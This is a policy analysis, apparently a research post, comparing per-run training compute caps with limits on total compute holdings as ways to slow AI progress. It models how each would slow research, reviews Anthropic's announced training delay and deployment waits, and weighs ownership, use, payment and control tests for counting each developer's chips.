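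The two kinds of limit would encourage different adaptations. A company under a per-run cap has a strong reason to look for methods that get more out of each permitted run, but it can use as much compute as it likes in the search. Under a holdings limit, the search has to use less compute, because every experiment occupies chips that the company could use for something else.

DeepSeek is the usual example of successful adaptation. US export controls restricted its access to advanced chips, and it trained V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with almost 31 million GPU-hours on H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. The comparison exaggerates the effect of DeepSeek's algorithms, because the two companies also used different data, and V3 learned partly from another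 DeepSeek model.

Five of the 36 innovations in Barnett's dataset came from DeepSeek, and the experiments behind them used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Eight H100s would need more than five years to do that much computation, while 10,000 would need less than two days. The export controls left DeepSeek with far more compute than the tightest limits Barnett considered would allow, so its success does not show that researchers could adapt to such limits.

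A fixed limit on holdings also becomes less restrictive as methods improve, because each experiment takes less time on the same chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's performance. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s, so a laboratory at the strictest hardware limit in Barnett's study could now train about 2,900 models of that quality a year.

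## How much would each limit slow research done by AI systems?

A fixed per-run cap weakens as training methods improve. On the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress, a capped run can match one done seven months earlier with ten times as much compute. A tenfold cut in all research compute might slow progress about sixfold. Both figures come from models, since no company has worked under either limit. The closest real case is Anthropic's decision to delay one training run by six weeks, which forecasters expect to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

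### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

Forecasters often describe a model by its effective compute, meaning the FLOP used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year, a run of C FLOP in t years' time will be worth C × aᵗ FLOP with today's methods. A capped run therefore matches one that is ten times as large and uses today's methods after

t = 1 / log₁₀(a) years

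Estimates of *a* vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range from 3 to 60. The table also includes the tenfold rate that Davidson mentions as a rumour, and a rate of 1.9, which corresponds to Tillman's figure for runs that stay very small.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a 10²⁶ run to match an earlier 10²⁷ run | Worth of a 10²⁶ run after two years, in FLOP with the old methods |
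|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 3.6 years | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10²⁸ |
| 60 times | 7 months | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |

Estimates of efficiency gains vary partly because researchers measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. Test scores reflect reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which measures of pretraining alone leave out.

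The other uncertainty is how much of the measured progress would continue if runs stopped growing, because some methods help only at large scale. Davidson thinks this makes little difference to the companies' own figures. If a company compares its new methods with those of a few months ago, the two sets of runs are nearly the same size, so growth in scale can explain little of the gain. In that case, the slowest row would overstate how much a cap slows progress. But Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

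A regulator could keep lowering the cap to hold capability constant, but it would have to cut the cap by about 9 percent a month if efficiency tripled each year, and by 29 percent a month if efficiency rose sixtyfold a year. After two years at the faster rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 2.8 × 10²², which 27 H100s can perform in a month. Barnett warns that developers could then train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that compute rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model. Barnett therefore expects that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months will need some restrictions on research as well.

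The table also assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely if AI systems take over the research. Gains of 3, 10 and 60 times in three successive years would multiply to 1,800, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would match a run of 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP using the original methods.

### Has progress already sped up?

OpenAI and Anthropic recently published their models' pretraining loss, which bears on this question. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model that has not yet had any reinforcement learning predicts unseen text, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

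In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

This factor of seven does not belong in the table above. Loss falls both when a company finds better methods and when it trains a larger model, and a per-run cap would stop only the larger models. Separating the two effects would require knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

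gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a company executive described the model it completed around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied improvements that people had already found, and then used its surplus chips for several larger runs in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any theory of AI-accelerated research has to explain the break better than this one does. If gw is right, much of the drop came from a backlog of improvements and from larger runs, and would not continue at that pace under a cap.

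The measurements have problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a change the figures may not correct for. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

A great deal of progress also doesn't show up in loss. Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

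Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to train models below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor them well enough. Better training methods would not weaken this limit as they would a FLOP cap, because they would only let a company reach it sooner and at lower cost. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presents Anthropic's figures, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also expects that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. A per-run cap would give them the same incentives, at least if it counted only pretraining.

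### A tenfold cut in research compute

A 2026 forum post on cutting compute tenfold, cited earlier for its definition of research compute, examines how much such a cut would delay progress from one level of AI capability to another. In one scenario, a company reaches the first level and then keeps its compute and staff constant. In the other, it permanently loses nine-tenths of its research compute at that point. The cut applies equally to experiments, research agents and final training runs.

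Forecasters usually calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training FLOP a company has accumulated by its current software efficiency. This works badly when the company's compute is suddenly cut. If forecasters divide the accumulated FLOP by ten, they exaggerate the slowdown, because the calculation immediately treats the company's best model as ten times worse even though the company still has that model. If they leave the accumulated FLOP unchanged, they understate the slowdown, because the calculation applies every new algorithm to training the company finished years ago, so losing hardware hardly changes the result.

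The post avoids both errors by applying each algorithm only to the training that comes after it:

E′ = T × S

E is the effective compute in the company's best model, and E′ is how much it adds per year. T is the speed of the training hardware in FLOP per year, and S is the efficiency of the software. The rate of AI progress, g, is the percentage growth of E, so

g = E′ / E = T × S / E

Software improves according to a second equation:

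S′ / S = R / Sᵖ

Here R is research effort, which depends on experiments and on human and AI labour. The exponent p describes how fast new ideas get harder to find. If p is 0, they never get harder to find. If p is 1, doubling the software's efficiency makes the next improvement of the same percentage twice as hard.

If the company's research compute is divided by k, training hardware is k times slower, so g immediately falls by a factor of k. Research effort falls by a smaller factor, m, because compute is not its only input and because the company would give up its least useful experiments first. Software therefore keeps improving faster than the models do, and g partly recovers as each new model uses these improvements.

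To find where it settles, compare the two companies when they reach the same capability E. Call their software S₀ without the cut and S₁ with it, and let N be the factor by which progress is slower. With hardware constant, progress settles at the growth rate of the software, so the second equation gives

N = m × (S₁ / S₀)ᵖ

The cut company needs better software to reach the same capability on slower hardware. Rearranging the equation for g gives S = g × E / T. With the cut, g is N times smaller and T is k times smaller, so

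S₁ / S₀ = k / N

Substituting this into the formula for N gives N = m × (k / N)ᵖ, and therefore

N = (m × kᵖ)^(1/(1+p))

N always lies between m and k. If ideas never get harder, p is 0 and N equals m, so progress slows exactly as much as research effort does. If ideas get harder extremely fast, N approaches k, because better software can no longer make up for lost hardware. If research effort falls by the full factor k, progress does too, whatever the value of p.

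If k = 10, m = 4 and p = 1, for example, progress drops to a tenth of its former rate, then recovers until it is about 6.3 (√40) times slower than it would have been at the same capability. The cut company's software is then about 1.6 times as efficient as its uncut counterpart's was at that capability.

The post tested the formula with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, modified to treat training the same way. Across many combinations of plausible parameters, the median slowdown was about 6, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. With the other parameters at their medians, changing the capability level at which the cut happens only moved the slowdown between 5.2 and about 6. For a cut two years before AI can automate coding, the median slowdown was about 5.

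A slowdown factor multiplies the time remaining, so the delay it adds depends on when compute is cut. If a company would otherwise go from automated coding to superintelligence in six months, a sixfold slowdown turns that into three years. If only one month remains, the same slowdown adds five months.

The formula also gives rough answers for other cuts, if research effort keeps responding to compute in the same way. Since a tenfold cut makes progress 6 times slower, a k-fold cut makes it about k^0.78 times slower. Halving research compute would make progress 1.7 times slower, and a hundredfold cut would make it 36 times slower. Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15 percent cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. For their sample company, the cap is a 4.3-fold cut, which would make progress about three times slower by this rule. The two estimates agree if the explosion would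 otherwise take about six months.

One of the most important assumptions behind the result is how strongly research effort responds to experiment compute, and the figure for it comes from polling AI researchers. The current rate of software progress is even more uncertain and explains most of the width of the interval. The post also treats training as one continuous run. A new design may force a company to restart training from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the hardware, so the true slowdown may be somewhat larger. But a real company would protect whatever contributed most to progress instead of cutting everything equally, and this would make the slowdown smaller.

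The factor of six is also relative to a company whose compute has stopped growing. Companies are buying chips quickly, so a holdings limit that removed nine-tenths of their compute and prevented further growth would slow them by more than a factor of six relative to their present course.

### A per-run cap in the same equations

The post does not cover per-run caps, but its equations can describe one. Suppose that a cap holds runs to a k-th of the size a company would otherwise choose. To reach the same capability, the company needs software that is k times as efficient, which makes the next improvement harder by a factor of kᵖ. It still has all its compute for experiments and agents, so research effort does not fall, and

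N = kᵖ

If p is 1, a cap at a tenth of the usual run size makes progress ten times slower, compared with 6.3 times slower in the earlier example, where the company lost nine-tenths of all its research compute. A company with less hardware can respond to slower progress by training each model for longer, so its runs end up only about 1.6 times smaller. The slowdown is greater under a per-run cap because the company can't use longer training to make its runs bigger.

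If ideas get harder to find more slowly, with p at 0.5, the cap makes progress 3.2 times slower and the cut in compute, still with m = 4, makes it 5.4 times slower. The two effects are equal when p is about 0.78. In these equations, p is the inverse of *r*, and software progress can accelerate without more hardware, producing a software-driven intelligence explosion, only if *r* is above 1 and so p is below 1. A per-run cap is therefore weaker, compared with a cut in total compute, when software progress could be more explosive.

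A fixed cap also restricts a company less as research speeds up, because faster progress makes long training runs pointless. In the model, a company's natural run size is its yearly training compute divided by g. Suppose the company with a million H100s uses a sixth of them for training, which gives about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If its effective compute grows tenfold a year, g is 2.3 and its natural run is about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times a cap of 10²⁶. If progress became ten times as fast, the natural run would shrink to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the cap would no longer restrict the company. So the cap could considerably slow the approach to an intelligence explosion but would do little once it was under way. A holdings limit would still restrict research at that stage.

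Even the early effect depends on the cap being well below the compute companies want to use for a training run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. For a company with training runs of that size, k is close to 1 and a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would hardly slow it.

### Can AI labour replace experiments?

All of these estimates depend on what happens when a company has a huge number of AI researchers but a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, each input is a bottleneck for the other. Small differences below 1 matter a lot. With equal weights on labour and compute, an unlimited number of researchers could increase the output of a fixed stock of chips by at most 2 times if the elasticity is 0.5, and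 by at most 32 times if it is 0.83.

The argument that compute will prevent a software-driven explosion rests on studies of other industries, which often find elasticities below 1. In Forethought's 2025 article on compute bottlenecks, Davidson replied that those studies cover modest changes in the mix of labour and capital, while automation could multiply research labour many times over with the same chips. Companies would then have time to reorganise the work around scarce compute, and their AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale, and look for improvements that need few experiments. These are good reasons not to extrapolate from factories to AI laboratories, but they cannot establish the right figure for the laboratories.

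Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. Two versions of the model gave opposite results. Labour and compute were substitutes when the model counted research compute directly, but complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, when it assumed that useful experiments need more compute each year as frontier models grow. Data on four companies over ten years are not enough to show which version is right.

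In each case in the table, a company loses nine-tenths of the compute it uses for experiments and training but keeps all its research labour. Labour and compute have equal weight and start at equal levels, and p is 1.

| Elasticity | Research labour | Fall in research effort, m | Slowdown, N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Starting level | 5.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 9.9 times | 10 times |
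| 2 | Starting level | 2.3 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 1.1 times | 3.4 times |

If labour and compute are complements, automation makes a limit on experiments more effective, because the additional researchers have too little compute to work with. If labour and compute are substitutes, automation lets the company do almost as much research as before. Progress still slows by a factor of 3.4 in the last row, but only because training the models takes longer.

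However, AI labour also needs chips, so a holdings limit that removes nine-tenths of a company's compute also removes nine-tenths of its capacity to run research agents. If agents do all the research, experiment compute and labour both fall tenfold, and in this simple model research effort falls tenfold whatever the elasticity. The dispute over the elasticity therefore matters less for a limit on all compute than for one that restricts only experiments. It matters for a per-run cap because the cap reduces neither input. If experiments are a bottleneck, the company's fixed stock of chips will itself slow a software-driven explosion. Otherwise, a growing population of agents can keep raising efficiency within the permitted run size.

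*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an extreme form of the bottleneck view, in which algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute and not on labour. It measures capability by a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a person would need. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. By the same logic, a holdings limit that stopped compute from growing would eventually bring progress close to a halt. The paper describes its assumption as contestable. Because the model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, its results are not evidence against one.

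### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued, much as it would under a per-run cap.

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay itself (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

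The figure is small partly because the delayed run benefits from six more weeks of research. That research improves efficiency by about 14 percent if methods get three times better each year, and by 30 percent if they get ten times better, so the delayed model will be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. Anthropic can also use the run's chips for experiments in the meantime. The main loss is that its researchers wait six more weeks for a stronger AI assistant.

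A permanent cap would have a larger effect, because the company could never train the bigger model. The estimate shows how little a single postponement achieves if research continues, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a lasting cap. It also comes from one model of AI progress. If large-scale pretraining matters more than it does in that model, for example because the value of some methods becomes clear only in the biggest runs, even a six-week postponement would delay progress by more than three days.

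Amodei also announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and he suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if a company kept to it throughout the acceleration, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

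Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's. In both cases the final delay is longer than a single wait because researchers start using each new model late and the lost progress accumulates. The delay is still no more than a few months because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait.

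These deployment lags apply to the research agents that a per-run cap doesn't affect, though they don't limit the size of a run or the number of chips. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that a cap on research compute is about as good as a deployment lag or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more lasting benefits.

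## Whose compute counts toward an actor's total?

A limit on total compute needs a rule for which chips count toward each company's total. A rule based on ownership would barely affect Anthropic or OpenAI, because they rent nearly all the hardware they use. If the aim is to slow research, a better test is who could switch a chip to research at short notice. That is harder to observe than who owns the chip or pays for it, so a law would probably have to combine several tests. Limiting each company separately also gives large companies a reason to split up.

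### Four tests

An ownership test counts a chip toward the total of whoever has legal title to it. A use test assigns it to the company whose models or experiments run on it. A payment test assigns it to the company that pays for it, whether or not it is in use. A control test assigns it to whoever can decide to use it for research.

A company that buys chips and uses them only for itself has the same total under all four tests. But Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute from large cloud companies, and that Oracle uses its AI chips mainly to serve cloud customers. An ownership test would therefore restrict Oracle, which mostly rents out its compute, but not the customers who use it. This reliance on cloud companies may lessen a little. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic intends to set up its own data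 centres, although a company can own a data centre without owning the chips inside.

### How much compute five developers use

The best public figures measure the compute developers use. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The estimates convert chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed on 8-bit operations, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s (*AI Chip Users*, 2026).

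| Developer | Median, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | A rival's estimate of its electrical power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
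| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Its known data centres |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes two ways of estimating OpenAI's compute. The first starts from OpenAI's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allowed for rounding and for the chance that the figure includes cooling, then inferred OpenAI's mix of chips from what Nvidia was selling at the time. That mix works out to about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent. The second method used OpenAI's cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, and gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods share few assumptions, so their agreement is reassuring.

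Anthropic had published no such power figure. Epoch AI used a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and allowed for a larger error because OpenAI may be biased about a competitor. Probably about half of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest. Epoch AI estimates that each megawatt supported 865 H100-equivalents on average, which gives a total of 1.19 million. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 fits this estimate less well, because it was only 42 percent as large as OpenAI's, while Anthropic's power in the memo was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for each chip.

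For DeepMind, Epoch AI started with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and estimated that 69 percent of them, or 3.42 million, were installed and running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35 percent of the cloud half, where businesses use its Gemini models, and 57 percent of the other half:

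3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

The published median is slightly higher because it comes from a simulation that varies every input. Much of the interval's width comes from the two guessed shares. If a law limited each developer to 2 million H100-equivalents, nobody could tell from public evidence whether DeepMind complied. The estimate for Meta's lab has the same weakness, since Meta also uses a large share of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

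All these totals are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, and finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year while OpenAI's is growing threefold.

### The same companies under each test

The table applies the four tests to the chips running at the end of 2025. The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents and are calculated from Epoch AI's medians, so they are no more certain than those medians.

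| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Almost none | Almost none | 3.4 |
| Use | 1.19 | 1.74 to 2.2 | 2.3, of which DeepMind 1.6 |
| Payment | 1.19 | 1.74 | 2.3 |
| Control | 1.07 | 1.74 | 2.3 |

Google's 3.4 million chips include about 1.1 million that serve outside cloud customers, including Anthropic. Google cannot simply take those chips back while the customers' contracts last. Of the remaining 2.3 million, about 0.7 million do other work for Google, such as ranking advertisements, and Google could reassign them to DeepMind at any time. A limit on DeepMind's own use would not count those 0.7 million chips, so the limit should apply to the parent company and everything it controls.

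Most of the other differences in the table come from models that developers offer through partner clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models and run them in their own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that including this computation changes a developer's total by about 10 to 25 percent. It counts the chips for Anthropic because Anthropic pays for them and records all the revenue. It leaves them out for OpenAI because OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran its models, and before 2026 it recorded only 20 percent of the revenue. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

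The 10 percent figure for Anthropic is an estimate. The company reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of revenue in 2025. If that was 20 to 40 percent of what customers spent on Claude through those partners, those customers spent roughly $1 billion, or between a fifth and a quarter of Anthropic's revenue from inference. Inference took less than half of the company's compute, so the partners' share of the total was about a tenth.

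The published figures give OpenAI 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic. If partner clouds count for both companies, the ratio could be as high as 1.8, and if they count for neither, it is about 1.6. With the same chips, OpenAI would have been under a limit of 2 million H100-equivalents if partner clouds were excluded and possibly over it if they were included.

There is a good case for excluding partner clouds from a limit meant to slow research. Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over these chips and so be unable to move them to research. But OpenAI's researchers could run their own AI agents through Microsoft's service and pay by the token. OpenAI would neither own nor rent the chips, so a test based only on control of hardware would not count this work. The law would need an exception that counts any computation used for a developer's research, whoever runs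 the machines.

Who falls under Greg Jensen's proposal to supervise firms with more than 5 percent of the world's AI compute also depends on the choice of test. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Meta's lab had 996,000, which is just under 5 percent of those sold and over 6 percent of those running. Meta as a whole owned about 2.3 million, well over 5 percent of either total.

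### Rented and idle chips

In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. It also rents part of a second site, Colossus 2. Based on figures for the end of 2025, the Colossus 1 deal alone would cut SpaceXAI's total by about half and raise Anthropic's by a quarter under a use test, but would change neither total under an ownership test.

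According to capefearadvisors' summary of SpaceX's prospectus in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A law that exempted short rentals would have to specify whether this counts as a three-year or a three-month contract. Companies could also easily exploit such an exemption by renewing short contracts indefinitely.

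If short rentals do count, the law has to specify when to count them. If the count took place on one day a year, a company could return its rented chips the day before. An average over the year is harder to manipulate but allows temporary surges above the limit. Under a limit of one million chips, a company with 900,000 of its own could rent 400,000 more for three months. Its average for the year would be exactly one million, but its peak would be 1.3 million. Averaging therefore makes the limit resemble a period budget. A regulator that wanted to restrict how fast a company can do research at any moment would have to count the peak.

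It is harder to decide whether rented chips should also count toward the landlord's total. If they count only for the tenant, SpaceX can build as large a fleet as it can rent out, and take the chips back within 90 days. Counting them for both parties closes that gap, but it makes the companies' totals add up to more chips than exist. It also gives landlords less reason to rent out spare capacity, since doing so frees no room under their limits. A compromise would count a rented chip for the landlord as well only if the landlord can reclaim it within a fixed period, such as six months. SpaceX's rented chips would then count for both parties, while chips on a firm five-year lease would count only for the tenant.

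Whether an actor's total includes the compute it pays for or only the compute it uses matters when capacity sits idle. Anthropic has promised its three largest cloud suppliers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, a combined minimum of $276.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. A test based on payment would count any chips that stood idle under these contracts. A test based on use would ignore them, so a company could keep a second fleet in reserve and switch it on when a promising line of research appeared.

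A payment test should still count delivered chips, not promised dollars. As Sean points out, the cloud companies are paid only as they deliver the capacity, much of which may not exist yet. The same problem arises with chips that an owner has bought but not installed. Google's 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 included more than 1.5 million that were probably not yet running and so could not have been used for research.

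Long contracts would also make a new limit expensive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic must honour its commitments even if its customers leave. If a government set a limit below the capacity Anthropic had already reserved, the company would have to pay for chips it could not use or find another tenant for them. Finding a tenant would protect Anthropic's finances but move the research elsewhere without necessarily reducing it.

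### One fleet with many parties

A single set of chips can involve half a dozen companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes an Anthropic deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, or about a million H100-equivalents at the average efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Google's fleet. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale, and it covers part of the lenders' losses.

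The chips will go into five data centres that belong to other specially created companies. Two of these projects are joint ventures involving Fluidstack, a cloud company. Fluidstack rents all five buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent.

An ownership test would assign the million chips to AI XPV Platform, which exists to hold the chips, the lease and the debt. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers in similar ways through 2028. If each deal gets its own company, an ownership register will list many separate owners, none of them especially large, even if nobody intended to evade a limit. Tests based on use, payment or control would all assign the chips to Anthropic, at least until it defaults. Before then, the guarantees from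 Broadcom and Google should not count toward either company's total, because they give neither company any say over how the chips are used.

Joint ventures between developers are more difficult, because more than one party may have some control. Suppose the limit is one million chips, and two developers that have 900,000 each together put another 400,000 into a company they own equally. If the law treats the company as a separate actor, both developers comply. Splitting its chips between them takes each to 1.1 million, and counting all of its chips for each takes each to 1.3 million. The last method counts the shared chips twice, giving a combined total of 2.6 million when there are only 2.2 million, but it is the right one if each developer can use the whole shared fleet in turn.

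### What existing rules would cover

California's SB 53 has the broadest definition of a corporate group. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the company, directly or through intermediaries. This includes parents, subsidiaries and sister companies. SB 53 applies the definition to revenue, not compute, but a limit on compute holdings could use it to add up a group's chips.

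The US export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, based its "affiliates rule" on ownership. The agency keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The list used to cover only the organisations named on it, and the agency worried that they would set up new companies faster than officials could list them. The rule, published in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together own at least 50 percent.

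The government suspended the rule in November 2025 during trade talks with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. The US Treasury has applied a similar 50 percent test to financial sanctions for many years, so banks and exporters know how to work with one.

Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, explains how the affiliates rule applies along a chain of ownership. If two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of a third, the third is restricted. If the third then owns half of a fourth, the fourth is restricted too, although the listed companies' combined interest in it is only 25 percent. This is sensible for deciding who needs a licence, but a holdings limit also needs a method for calculating how many of the fourth company's chips to add to each owner's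 total, and the affiliates rule doesn't provide one.

Kharon also notes that the rule leaves out companies that a listed organisation controls without owning half, parents of listed organisations, and companies in the United States. The agency treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that exporters must investigate. Amazon's stake in Anthropic shows why investigation may be better than automatic attribution. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon held $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in nonvoting preferred stock, together just under a fifth of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation at the time. Adding Anthropic's compute to Amazon's on this basis would treat two companies that make their own research decisions as one actor. But Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's compute, so it has more influence than an ordinary minority investor.

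The Diffusion Framework, the abandoned export rule that capped chip sales to most countries, used the location of a company's headquarters to deal with subsidiaries abroad. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes an exception for companies in the chip supply chain. To qualify, a company had to be located and headquartered outside the prohibited countries and have no ultimate parent headquartered in one. The test would have excluded a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. But a test of the buyer does not cover an unrelated customer who later rents the chips.

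To find tenants, a regulator needs cloud companies to identify their customers. The US Department of Commerce proposed such a duty in January 2024, but only for foreign customers, so it would not have covered what Anthropic rents from Amazon. The affiliates rule is a stronger model. An exporter that knows a listed organisation owns part of a foreign customer must establish how much, and if it cannot, it generally needs a licence before shipping. A cloud company under a similar duty would have to refuse large customers whose owners it could not identify. Each intermediary would also have to pass the information on. In the TPU deal, for example, the building owners lease to Fluidstack, not Anthropic.

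The next table applies three of these approaches to an invented developer and shows which chips each would add to its total.

| Chips | Control, as in SB 53 | 50 percent ownership | Cloud customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own, 200,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A wholly owned subsidiary's abroad, 300,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Those of a company it controls with a 40 percent stake, 400,000 | Yes | No | No |
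| Its parent's, 600,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Rented from an unrelated cloud company, 500,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 1.5 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Corporate control and customer records cover the full 2 million only when used together. Customer records matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic, while corporate control matters most for Google and Meta.

### Dividing a company, or sharing a total

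Any per-actor limit creates an incentive to spread compute across more actors. Suppose the limit had been one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would have had to give up a combined 1.5 million or so, a quarter of what the five developers used. Two new companies could then have rented all of those chips and stayed within the limit. Total AI compute would have been the same, but divided among seven developers instead of five.

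SB 53's definition would cover the new companies if one of the old ones controlled them. It would probably not cover a company that split in two and gave its shareholders stock in both halves, because no single person would necessarily control both. A law could add together the compute of companies with largely the same shareholders, but competing listed companies often share many investors. The law could also treat companies that exchange unpublished methods as one actor, much as Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer when counting training compute.

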